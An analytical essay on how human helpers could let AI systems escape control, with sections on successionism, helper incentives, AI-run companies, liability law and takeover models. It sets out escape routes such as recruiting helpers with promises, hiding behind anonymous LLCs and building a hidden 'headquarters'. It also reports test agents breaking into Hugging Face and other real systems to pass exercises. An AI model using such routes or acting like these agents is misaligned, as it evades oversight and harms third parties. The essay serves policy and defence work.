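Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), is the most eminent scientist to defend succession in public. He said in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that "we should not resist succession". In a podcast interview two years later, he gave four reasons to think it inevitable: humanity has no single authority that could decide on a different course and enforce it; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton says the successors could include humans who enhance themselves with AI, and thinks people could be proud of their successors, much as parents are of their children.

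The last of these reasons is the weakest, because the cleverest people don't run most countries, and institutions regularly prevent capable individuals from taking whatever they want. Even if all four reasons were true, they would show only that succession will happen. It could still be bad and worth delaying, like many other things that people can't prevent.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj, makes the moral claim more directly. He wants humanity to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. In his view, a powerful AI would also have to be conscious, among other things, to qualify. He fears that the current race between companies will produce something unworthy, so he supports international coordination to slow the race. Someone who accepted his view would have a strong reason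 to report an escaped AI, because people can't tell from an escape whether the AI is conscious or good.

People often add Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, to this list, but his views are known only secondhand. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that he heard Page argue with Elon Musk at a party, defend digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and call Musk a "speciesist" for favoring humans. Musk has told a similar story many times, but he isn't a neutral witness because he later co-founded OpenAI as a rival to Google. What Page said in a late-night argument also may not have been his considered opinion.

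In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that successionist views spread because they ease a painful conflict. Many people build AI or benefit from it, but also hear that it may be disastrous for humanity. They can resolve this conflict by quitting, by deciding that the risk is nonsense, or by deciding that the replacement of humans would be good, or at least inevitable. Kulveit therefore expects successionist ideas to become more popular as AI improves, helped by familiar stories about progress, evolution and children who surpass their parents.

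This explanation is plausible, but it can't show that the views are false, because people can believe true things for comforting reasons. It would also apply to people who dismiss the risk because their salaries depend on AI. If Kulveit is right, successionists should be more common inside AI companies than outside, which matters because people inside are the ones with access to the models.

Approving of succession is different from helping an AI escape, and nobody has documented a case in which a believer in succession deliberately freed an AI. Sutton gives talks and publishes research, and Faggella writes essays and holds events, all of which is legal and open to reply. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes a paper for the UK's 2023 AI summit that includes a more drastic scenario, in which sympathizers who see machines as a stage of evolution give an AI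 the goal of preserving itself. According to the article, critics such as the linguist Emily Bender think such warnings distract from more pressing harms.

The belief could still matter if it stops people from reporting an AI, even if they never help it directly. In the first section's example, with 1% helpers and 10% reporters, the AI had a 9% chance of finding a helper before someone reported it. If half of the reporters decided that the AI had as much right to the future as they did, and so didn't report it, that chance would rise to about 17%.

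### How many people feel this way?

Nobody knows how common these motives are, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge when discussing people who might direct an AI to undermine human control. They add that experts more commonly worry about an AI that undermines control because it is itself misaligned. Their best figure on attachment comes from OpenAI, which found signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users. That would be about a million of 700 million users, though OpenAI measured strong feelings, not willingness to break a law.

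A 2023 survey of a representative sample of US adults by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that 71% agreed with the statement "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AIs. Respondents had to assume that the AI was sentient, and agreeing that someone deserves respect requires no sacrifice. Only 20% thought that any existing AI was sentient, so at most 20% could have supported rights for an AI on the grounds that it can feel today. Many people would evidently sympathize with a sentient AI but prefer that nobody build one, since 69% in the same survey supported a ban on developing sentient AI. A ban on AI smarter than humans had 63% support.

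Figures on support for AI replacing humanity are much less reliable. Andrew Critch, a researcher who works on extinction risk, wrote from memory that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had discussed the subject with argued that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and about another 5% that it would be good. These conversations had no fixed question, and people who enjoy shocking opinions may have been especially keen to talk to him. A proper survey of staff at AI companies could settle the matter fairly cheaply, if the companies allowed it and the staff trusted it to be anonymous.

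Even an accurate count of sympathizers wouldn't show how many are dangerous, because a sympathizer also needs access, though one person with both can be enough. Suppose each of the 21,000 people who signed the GPT-4o petition had a 1 in 10,000 chance of copying the model to a private server if they could. If they all had access, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 88%. None of them is known to have had the weights, so the real chance was close to zero. If 2,000 employees had access and were just as willing, the chance would be about 18%. Limiting access to 200 of them would reduce it to about 2%, even if they remained just as willing.

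### Siding with the winner

A person could also help an AI out of self-interest, without liking it or approving of its goals, because he expects it to take over and hopes it will reward those who helped. Unlike the administrator in the first section, who was paid at once, this helper can expect a reward only if the takeover succeeds.

The same round numbers show when this would appeal to someone who cares only about himself. Suppose a takeover would cost him $10 million, his help adds 1 in 10,000 to its chance, and the AI promises to spare him that loss. The table shows how likely the AI must be to keep its word for him to gain by helping, first with no risk of punishment and then with a 10% chance of getting caught and paying a $1 million penalty.

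| Chance of takeover without his help | Trust needed, no penalty | Trust needed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9% | No promise is enough |

Someone who thinks a takeover is fairly likely anyway sees helping as a small sacrifice, worth making even if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI will keep its promise. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely needs to trust the AI far more before helping, and a modest penalty deters him completely. An AI looking for helpers would therefore benefit from convincing people that it will inevitably win, and anyone who sincerely preaches this makes its recruiting easier.

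The AI might not keep its promise, because after a takeover no court could make it pay and it would no longer need the helper. But rewarding 1,000 helpers with $10 million each would cost only $10 billion, or 0.01% of a year's world output, so even a slight preference for honesty might be enough to persuade it to pay. The AI might also want other AIs to see that it pays its debts.

The helper has no good way to find out in advance whether the AI will keep its promise. An AI that planned to cheat him would make the same promise, so he learns nothing from hearing it. He also learns nothing from a record of small promises kept, because a patient deceiver would keep those too. The AI that made the promise may also not be the one that ends up in power, if later versions have different goals or a rival system wins.

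Recruiting in secret is another reason to doubt an AI's promises. If people could rely on them, the AI could bargain openly with governments and companies, offering useful work in return for money or rights, and wouldn't need a takeover to get them. An AI that recruits in secret may be doing so because its promises are unreliable. It might also be honest but expect humans to break their side of an open bargain, which is not an absurd fear, since governments keep some of their agreements badly. The helper can't tell which explanation is true.

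A prudent helper would ask to be paid in advance, but then he would be helping for profit, and the AI could offer him only the money it already had. Vidkun Quisling had no guarantee of a reward when he declared himself prime minister of Norway as German troops invaded in April 1940. The Germans dropped him within a week because he caused them more problems than he solved. Two years later they gave him the title of minister-president, under a German commissioner who held the real power. A Norwegian firing squad shot him after the war.

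## What the law asks of helpers, and how incentives could be changed

The prospect of a penalty can deter a helper who doubts that an AI will take over, but only if the law penalises the help he gives. Existing law mostly determines who pays after an agent has done harm, and applies much less to the people who supply the agent with money, accounts or computing power beforehand.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

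Suppose a man gives an agent $5,000, tells it to make money, and later finds that it has cheated a shop out of $50,000. The shop can't sue the agent, because under current US law software can't own property, take on obligations or pay damages. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) cites an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, which concludes that a user, developer, platform or someone else the law recognises must pay.

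The owner is the obvious party to hold responsible. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. These rules make the person being represented legally responsible for much of what the agent does on the job, but they assume that both sides agreed to the arrangement. An AI can't legally agree to anything, so courts can apply the rules only by analogy.

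Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it should check back and whether it may pass work to others. With human agents, principals deal with such gaps by rewarding good results, monitoring them and punishing misconduct. Kolt warns that these methods may not work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. They work even less well if the owner has stopped monitoring the software.

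Victims can also sue the developer. A California law signed in October 2025, AB 316, stops developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, as Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) reports. The same rule applies to people who modify or use an AI. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own mistakes.

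Payment firms are usually the last to bear losses. American rules generally require a bank to refund a consumer for a payment he didn't authorize, but not for one made by someone he gave his card or login to. A bank could argue that this exception covers an owner who gives his agent a card. Ant's promise to cover losses from agents' mistakes is a contract with its own customers, and a shop cheated by an agent may not be one of them.

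If the owner is anonymous, dead or broke, and the developer did nothing wrong, nobody pays for the damage. Even a solvent owner can lose only what he has, so someone with $50,000 has no more to lose from a $100 trillion lawsuit than from a $50,000 one. Liability therefore does little to discourage the largest risks.

There is still little case law on agents that spend money. In the most prominent enforcement action of 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection law, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A win for the states would encourage developers to be careful, but it wouldn't settle who is legally responsible for an agent that spends money.

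### Companies with nobody in them

Software can't own property, but a company can, and software might control the company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explained how in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015):

1. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC) with himself as the only member, or owner.
2. He adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
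3. He transfers money and other assets to the company.
4. He resigns. The company can still hold property, sign contracts and go to court, but no human owns or runs it.

The fourth step is the doubtful one, because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern answers that an operating agreement may be able to override this rule in some states, and that two such companies could each be the other's only member. No legislature intended this, and a judge would probably find a reason to dissolve such a company, but would first have to learn that it existed. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki found the idea alarming, partly because states compete for company registrations and have little reason to ask who controls the companies.

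An agent with a willing human helper doesn't need Bayern's ownerless company. *How to Count AIs* points out that many states let an LLC's owners stay off the public record, and that the federal government now exempts companies formed in the United States from reporting who owns them. A helper can therefore remain the owner on paper and do whatever the agent asks. This is easier and legally much safer than having no owner, and an outsider would have trouble telling the company from any other small business.

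### Manfred

In May 2026 an agent called Manfred reportedly formed a company by itself. Justice Conder had built it with ClawBank, his project to give agents access to banking. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes his claim that, as far as the company knew, no agent had done this before. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, adds that Manfred obtained a tax number, opened an insured bank account and set up a wallet for more than 30 kinds of digital asset. It planned to start trading crypto by the end of the month.

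Manfred probably did fill in the forms, which a 2026 model can easily do, but the forms require a human's details. The US tax authority requires a company applying for a number to name a responsible individual who has a taxpayer number, and banks have to identify the people behind a new business customer. BlockEden.xyz acknowledges that opening the account involved the identification that banking law demands. An AI has no passport or date of birth, so somebody must have supplied their own, presumably Conder, whose firm is in Kent, Ohio. Both reports of Manfred's independence depend heavily on Conder's word.

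Within weeks this was a commercial service. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced that customers of Meow, a financial technology company, could have an agent form an LLC and open its bank account in one conversation. Each agent could have its own LLC with a separate account and card. The announcement says that the agent "walks you through" the process, which implies that a person is at the keyboard. But that person may be needed for only a few minutes, while the company can operate for years. This could make it practical for one person to own fifty companies.

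### Laws against AI personhood

Several US states have passed laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). The Utah law also denies personhood to animals, bodies of water and the weather.

Tennessee's legislature had passed a bill of this kind by 20 April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Regulatory Review still called it pending in late June. However, the essay *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found such bills in twelve states and counts Tennessee among the four that have passed them. Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2 in March, and a Senate committee backed it in April. Ohio's bill was in a House committee in the spring, according to LegiList's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.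 South Carolina, Washington and Missouri had bills pending in June.

Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). His practical concern was that companies would blame an AI for accidents they should pay for themselves. That is a good reason for a law like California's, which deals with the excuse directly. A ban on personhood would address it only indirectly, since no American court treats an AI as a person today.

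It also does little about helpers. An LLC is a legal person whoever runs it, so Manfred's company could exist in a state where Manfred itself could never have rights. Ohio's bill would go further. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* says it would stop AIs from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, and would hold human owners or developers responsible for any harm. The bill might cover Manfred, but it could also cover a plumber who lets an AI agent pay his invoices.

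### Registered companies for AIs

*How to Count AIs* proposes the opposite approach, a corporate form called the A-corp. An identifiable human owns each A-corp, but AIs run it. The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager, which can issue weaker keys to other AIs, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Anyone doing business with the company checks the key against a public registry. Whatever an AI does with a valid key counts as the company's act, so a victim doesn't have to work out which copy of a model cheated them.

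The owner would normally lose no more than he put in, though courts could make him pay more if he gave the company too little capital, used it for fraud or told it to do wrong. *How to Count AIs* also predicts that A-corps will obey the law out of self-interest, because an AI needs money and compute to achieve almost anything, and a company that breaks the law may lose both. A manager that gives its keys to an AI with different goals will soon have nothing left, so the companies that survive should be the ones that choose carefully. This is plausible for a company that expects to be in business next year, but the risk of losing its money and compute later doesn't restrain one that can achieve all its goals in a week.

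Delaware, where a large share of American companies are incorporated, is considering a version of this. The proposed artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would have a single member and an AI agent as its manager. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe a supervised 30-month trial that excludes banking. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that agents will do business anyway, and that they will move offshore or onto anonymous networks if they have no legal way to operate.

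The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), has some strong provisions. An applicant must swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent. The company's assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount set by the state, and it must hold at least that much in cash or near-cash. The bill also presumes that an agent intended its acts and their foreseeable consequences, which would resolve much of the difficulty in cases that depend on a machine's intentions. An AIC may not be the member of another AIC, which blocks the simplest version of Bayern's two-company arrangement.

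However, the people behind an AIC could still stay anonymous. Only an entity organised in Delaware can apply for the trial, not an individual, and that entity then becomes the AIC's member. It could be an ordinary LLC whose owners are not on the public record. The draft requires applicants to name a human contact and disclose the criminal records of key personnel, but the contact might not be an owner. The committee in charge could and should require applicants to name their owners.

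Delaware also has something to gain. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Spotlight Delaware quotes Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez on the benefit of having a new kind of company to charge. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that she wrote the proposal with the founder of Norm Ai, which is helping to build the framework. Much like the bribed systems administrator, though with far better intentions, the state would collect the fees while most of any harm fell elsewhere.

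Corporate lawyers have criticized the plan. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet" from liability, and reports that Ann Lipton, who writes on business law, doubts the protection would work. Legislators won't consider the bill until 2027. Meanwhile, Delaware has passed a law that bars AI agents from being licensed as nurses or physicians (Morrison Foerster).

### Would lawful money replace secret help?

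Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who wrote *How to Count AIs* with a third author, made a bolder argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They imagine a capable AI with goals of its own. If it has no rights, people can take whatever it produces and switch it off when they like, so it gains little by cooperating and may do better to attack first. People can foresee this, which gives them a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein would let such AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then profit from trading over a long period, and either side would lose its future profits if it attacked.

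A simple calculation shows when this works. If a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing, it does better within the law when

value of what it can achieve lawfully > chance that a takeover succeeds × value of success

Suppose success is worth 1,000 to the AI and has a 1% chance. An attempt is then worth 10, so an AI with no lawful prospects would try. If rights give it lawful prospects worth 50, it would wait until the chance of success exceeded 5%. But it could spend its lawful earnings on compute and staff. If that spending raised the chance to 6%, an attempt would be worth 60, and the AI would try with better odds than it had without rights.

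The outcome depends largely on the AI's goals. If an AI with modest goals values a takeover at only 100 and its lawful prospects at 50, it would need better than even odds of success to give up those prospects for a takeover attempt. So rights could pacify an AI that mainly wants to keep running and finish its projects, but they are much less likely to satisfy one that wants as much of everything as it can get.

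The effect on helpers is similarly mixed. An AI that can rent servers openly doesn't need to deceive a vendor or find an accomplice who might report it, so lawful access would probably remove most of the demand for secret help with ordinary purchases. It would not reduce the demand for help that no honest person would sell, such as leaving an agent running where it should not be, and it would give the AI money to pay for that help. An A-corp could record the administrator's $100,000 bribe as a consulting fee. The registry would show who paid, but an auditor would have to ask what the payment was for.

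*How to Count AIs* suggests that other A-corps would help stop one that turned on people, because they also profit from law and order. This is less reassuring if many A-corps run on copies of the same model, since they might share the same goals and the same reasons to turn on people.

The two proposals also conflict. Registration is safe because people can shut the company down and take its assets. But if the owner can withdraw all the money at any time, the AI has little reason to value it, and the cooperation that Salib and Goldstein hope for has no basis. *How to Count AIs* concedes part of this in a footnote and suggests that a sensible owner might let a profitable AI spend some of the earnings on its own goals. Registration should come first because a legislature can repeal it, whereas rights strong enough to win an AI's trust would, by design, be hard to take back.

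### Changing the helper's choice

Lawmakers and companies can also work on the helpers directly. The main options differ in whom they reach and in how far they have got:

| Measure | Helpers it reaches | Cost to legitimate users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for agents | Unaware and indifferent sellers | Some privacy, some refused sales | Companies are developing them; a legal duty is a proposal |
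| Identity checks for rented compute | Indifferent cloud providers | Paperwork, less anonymity | Partly company practice; US proposal of 2024 for foreign customers |
| Spending limits | Owners who don't watch closely | Interrupted work | Company practice |
| Owner registration | Builders and patrons who hide | Fees, loss of privacy | Proposal |
| Liability insurance | Careless owners and adopters | Premiums | Voluntary product; a duty is a proposal |
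| Rewards for reporting | Profiting helpers, bystanders | False accusations | Established in securities law; for AI, an idea |
| Penalties for sustaining an uncontrolled system | Profiting helpers | Legal risk for researchers | General criminal law; wider penalties are a proposal |

*How to Count AIs* proposes requiring AI agents to show a registered key and sellers to verify it. Sellers who didn't would share the liability. The paper gives good reasons why the market won't do this by itself. Some sellers prefer anonymous customers, others would rather not know who they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI. Compulsory checks would affect indifferent helpers most, because they could no longer say they had no duty to check.

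But the proposal puts no new burden on people who buy things for themselves, so an agent can avoid the check by pretending to be a person. Sellers could prevent this only by checking everyone, which would reduce the public's privacy far more than most supporters probably intend.

**Checks on compute** achieve more for the effort, because every agent needs a computer and far fewer companies rent out servers than sell goods online. *How to Count AIs* compares a stolen copy of a model to DNA in a test tube, because the model is harmless until somebody runs it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but an agent with an American accomplice would easily get past this check.

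Repeating the check would be more useful. If a cloud company asked each large customer to confirm every month, in person or by video, that he still wanted his agents running, an agent whose owner had died would lose its servers within weeks. Each check would take an honest customer a few minutes. An accomplice could still confirm every month, but he would have to keep choosing to help, and people persuaded by an AI often change their minds within months.

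**Spending limits.** The limits that wallet companies offer apply to one wallet or session at a time. Because companies and cards are now so easy to create, one owner can run many agents, each with its own limit. Fifty agents with a limit of $500 each can spend $25,000 in total. A limit on the total spending of one person's agents would be firmer, but wallet companies would have to share customer information to enforce it. Since the owner could raise even this limit, it would protect only owners who want protection.

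A public registry of AI agents' owners mainly affects people who want to help an agent without being held responsible for it. It is cheap, and many countries already require something similar of ordinary companies. As with the invented Ethereum standard, however, people could list fake owners, so a registry that doesn't verify its entries would mostly record the honest ones.

Insurers could make owners more careful by charging more to cover risky agents and inspecting the riskiest. Some already sell cover for mistakes by AI, while others have moved to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed requiring liability insurance for dangerous AI systems and awarding extra damages when an accident shows that a far worse one could have happened.

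The extra damages matter because insurance premiums alone barely reflect the largest risks. If the administrator's policy pays at most $10 million, his 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $1,000 to the insurer and $10 billion to the world. The premium would then reflect only one ten-millionth of the expected harm. Insurance is still useful for smaller harms, such as cheated shops and broken servers, which will be much more common.

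A reward for reporting an AI's approach could be worth more than the AI's offer. The US securities regulator already pays people who report large frauds between 10% and 30% of the money it recovers. An administrator who could get $100,000 for helping or $200,000 for reporting would gain more by reporting, even if he cared only about himself. If a reward doubled the share of people who report in the first section's example, the AI's chance of finding a helper before the first report would fall from about 9% to under 5%, and its chance of finding three would fall from 1 in 1,331 to 1 in 9,261.

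Someone could build a rogue agent in order to report it and collect the reward, so the reward should go only to people who had no part in creating the agent. The reward would also attract false alarms about ordinary agents, whose owners would have to explain themselves. And it can't motivate a van driver who doesn't know he is working for an AI.

Reporting duties now fall on large developers. Illinois requires them to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger, and to pay for an outside audit every year (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). California's earlier law, SB 53, also requires the state to set up a channel for the public to report critical incidents, which can include a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls. Such a channel would have helped the bystander who spotted Mythos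 5's malware.

Someone who keeps an uncontrolled agent running can already be prosecuted if they take part in its fraud or hacking. It is less clear what law they break if they only pay its server bill. A narrow offence could cover anyone who knowingly supplies money, accounts or compute to an agent that no identifiable person can stop. Requiring knowledge would protect vendors who had no way to tell, and the law would need an exception for researchers who run such agents in closed tests.

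Since fines alone would probably not deter someone like the administrator, the threat would have to include prison. But a harsh penalty may make a helper who regrets what he has done afraid to come forward, so he keeps quiet and keeps helping. American competition law deals with this problem by letting a member of a price-fixing cartel escape prosecution if he is the first to confess. The same offer would suit an AI's accomplices, because each would know that another could confess first, and the AI would have no way to make them trust one another.

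## AI acting alone compared with AI that has human help

Penalties and rewards for helpers can't stop an AI that doesn't need them. How much helpers matter therefore depends on how one or more AI systems would take over, meaning gain decisive power over human societies against their will. In one threat model, the AI gets what it needs through its own skill, and in another, people supply it. A third possibility is that people hand over control piece by piece and no AI ever rebels.

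### An AI that relies on its own skill

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for the first model in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky thinks that AIs no cleverer than people would be dangerous because there could be so many of them. Earlier writers such as Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI so intelligent that it could invent new weapons or talk people into anything.

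His reason is that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. His figures come from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training a human-level AI takes about 10^30 computing operations and running one copy takes about 10^14 a second:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

The computing power used for training could thus run about 317 million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to train the model and to run each copy. If training took a thousandth as much and running a copy took the same amount, there would be about 317,000 copies, comparable to the workforce of a large company.

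Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first need a "headquarters" where they could run computers and build equipment without people being able to shut them down. He expects them to mostly behave well until they have one, like a population on the edge of revolt that avoids doomed attacks on the government and then rises quickly when it sees a real chance. He makes this argument in reply to people who expect plenty of warning.

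Some of the ways he describes for AIs to get a headquarters require only skill. For instance, the AIs might take over a company's servers and fake the work they were supposed to be doing. But he also expects them to recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment, and to have these people rent servers and buy property. A human would then officially own the headquarters, making it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger. He expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful too, because it is profitable. People therefore play a large part even in the best-known account of AIs defeating humanity by strength of numbers.

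Carlsmith is more doubtful that a power-seeking AI would gain power. An AI's hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time, and defenders will have AI too. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best organisations. Developing new technology can require laboratories, workers and slow experiments, which are hard to hide. But by the time such systems exist, people may have automated many more factories, vehicles and weapons.

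In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. His estimate covers both AIs that get help by paying, persuading or threatening people and AIs that act alone, so it can't show which are more dangerous.

### An AI that people supply

An AI that has human help needs to do much less than one acting alone. It only has to be useful, profitable, amusing or likeable, or else hide that it is an AI. Its owner may be able to pass identity checks that it can't, and a patron may pay its costs if it can't earn enough to cover them. Most of the people who help don't want an AI takeover, and many don't know that an AI is involved.

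Human help explains well how an AI could become rich and well connected. It explains the final step of a takeover less convincingly, because most helpers would stop if they saw the AI turn on people. The AI would then need enough strength of its own, or enough helpers who were too committed or too frightened to stop. The two models may therefore describe two stages of the same takeover, with human help mattering most at the beginning and the AI's own skill mattering most at the end.

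### Control handed over piece by piece

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which no AI plots anything. In its account, economies and governments serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The paper gives more weight to a less visible reason, that economies and states can't function without human work. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. A state funded by taxing its citizens has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and productive, and would lose much of that reason if it were funded by taxing AI profits instead.

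They list several incentives that push companies toward AI, besides the competitive pressure Hendrycks described. An AI can be copied in minutes, but a human expert takes years to train. Companies that employ people also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to software. Finally, people who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to use AI.

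If the economy grows tenfold while the share going to wages falls from 60% to 6%, workers earn the same total as before but have a tenth of their former influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy has grown.

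No one in this model is an accomplice. A manager who gives an agent one more permission isn't helping anything escape, and the agent may do exactly what he wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it would not be enough to make each AI system reliably follow its designer's intentions, though that would remove most of the danger in the other two models. Laws against helping an uncontrolled agent would not apply to the manager either.

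Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out resistance. He argues that they describe only feedback that makes matters worse, with society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people would notice, interpret what was happening and organise against it, so the process could slow, reverse or turn into open conflict.

There is some evidence that people would resist. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and that people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. Several US states have already passed laws against AI personhood, and some banks and shops turn AI agents away. But Jedlička is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would organise to stop the process. They answer that companies enriched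 by AI would wear down the resistance by using their money to influence politics and public opinion.

The disagreement seems to be mainly about timing. A strike works only while employers need workers, so people who resist after AI has replaced them have much less to bargain with. Jedlička is probably right that voters will fight back if AI begins to hurt them badly while most of them still have jobs, but if it makes them comfortable first, they may not want to resist until it is too late.

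Jedlička also suggests that some of the most serious disruption may come from the expectation of powerful AI as well as from the AI itself, and calls a break caused by that expectation a "social singularity". He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail all withdraw their money and make it fail. Belief in an AI's victory could similarly help bring that victory about, because people who expect the AI to win have a selfish reason to help it. But the same expectation could lead governments to ban AI systems that would have been harmless.

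### What agents did alone in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got onto the internet without permission, shared discoveries on a message board they improvised, and attacked other companies' systems. They were mainly looking for ways to pass the exercises. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

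Nobody told the agents to do this, and OpenAI doesn't report that they recruited any human. But people had provided nearly everything else:

- OpenAI supplied huge amounts of compute and switched off some of the usual safeguards in order to measure what the models could do.
- The test environments shared a software service that was connected to the internet.
- OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents kept trying ever riskier methods on tasks that may have had no solution.
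- During training, OpenAI had sometimes unintentionally rewarded models for getting around restrictions.
- Hugging Face users had left login details in public view.

OpenAI's staff had also missed a chance to stop the agents. On 27 June an alert led them to an earlier version of the message board, but those on duty decided the test could continue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of what happened on 27 June comes mainly from OpenAI.

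After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models didn't have to break out of their test environment, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the internet connection open. The instructions had told the models there was no connection, so they assumed that most of what they found was part of the exercise.

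In one run, the agent needed an email address to open an account, but the first providers it tried required a phone number. Although the agent could break into a security company's systems, it tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed. It then found a free provider that let it register without one.

The three models also behaved differently. The oldest continued after identifying its target as real, while the newest stopped at that point. Anthropic, which trained the models, considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion suits the company's interests, and it fits the newest model much better than the oldest.

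According to Axios, Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during tests. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes a much smaller case, in which an Australian asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class and it cancelled a stranger's booking to make room. He had supplied the account and the goal, but the assistant chose the method.

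These cases are good evidence that agents can gain unauthorized access without human help, but much weaker evidence that an AI could survive alone. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending the tests, and afterwards it restricted access to the model mainly responsible. An agent cut off by its developer would need another computer, and would have to pay for it itself, as in the schemes described earlier, or find someone else to pay.

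The agents don't seem to have been looking for independence. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The evidence is also skewed, because the developers were running hacking tests. If they had instead given the agents money and a list of freelancers, the year's incidents might have involved many more people. In the British test where an agent tried to slip malware past an open-source maintainer, it did turn to a person when it thought he could be useful.

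OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", a term Carlsmith used in 2021 for misbehavior by systems still weak enough to correct. He wanted such warnings to come early, but doubted they would be enough. If developers punish a system for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable systems will also be better at judging which attempts would fail. Fewer incidents in 2027 could mean either that the models behave better or that they have become better at avoiding detection.

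### How much risk does help add?

Let a be the chance that an AI takes over alone, h the chance that it finds help if it can't, and s the chance that the help is then enough. Human help adds

(1 − a) × h × s

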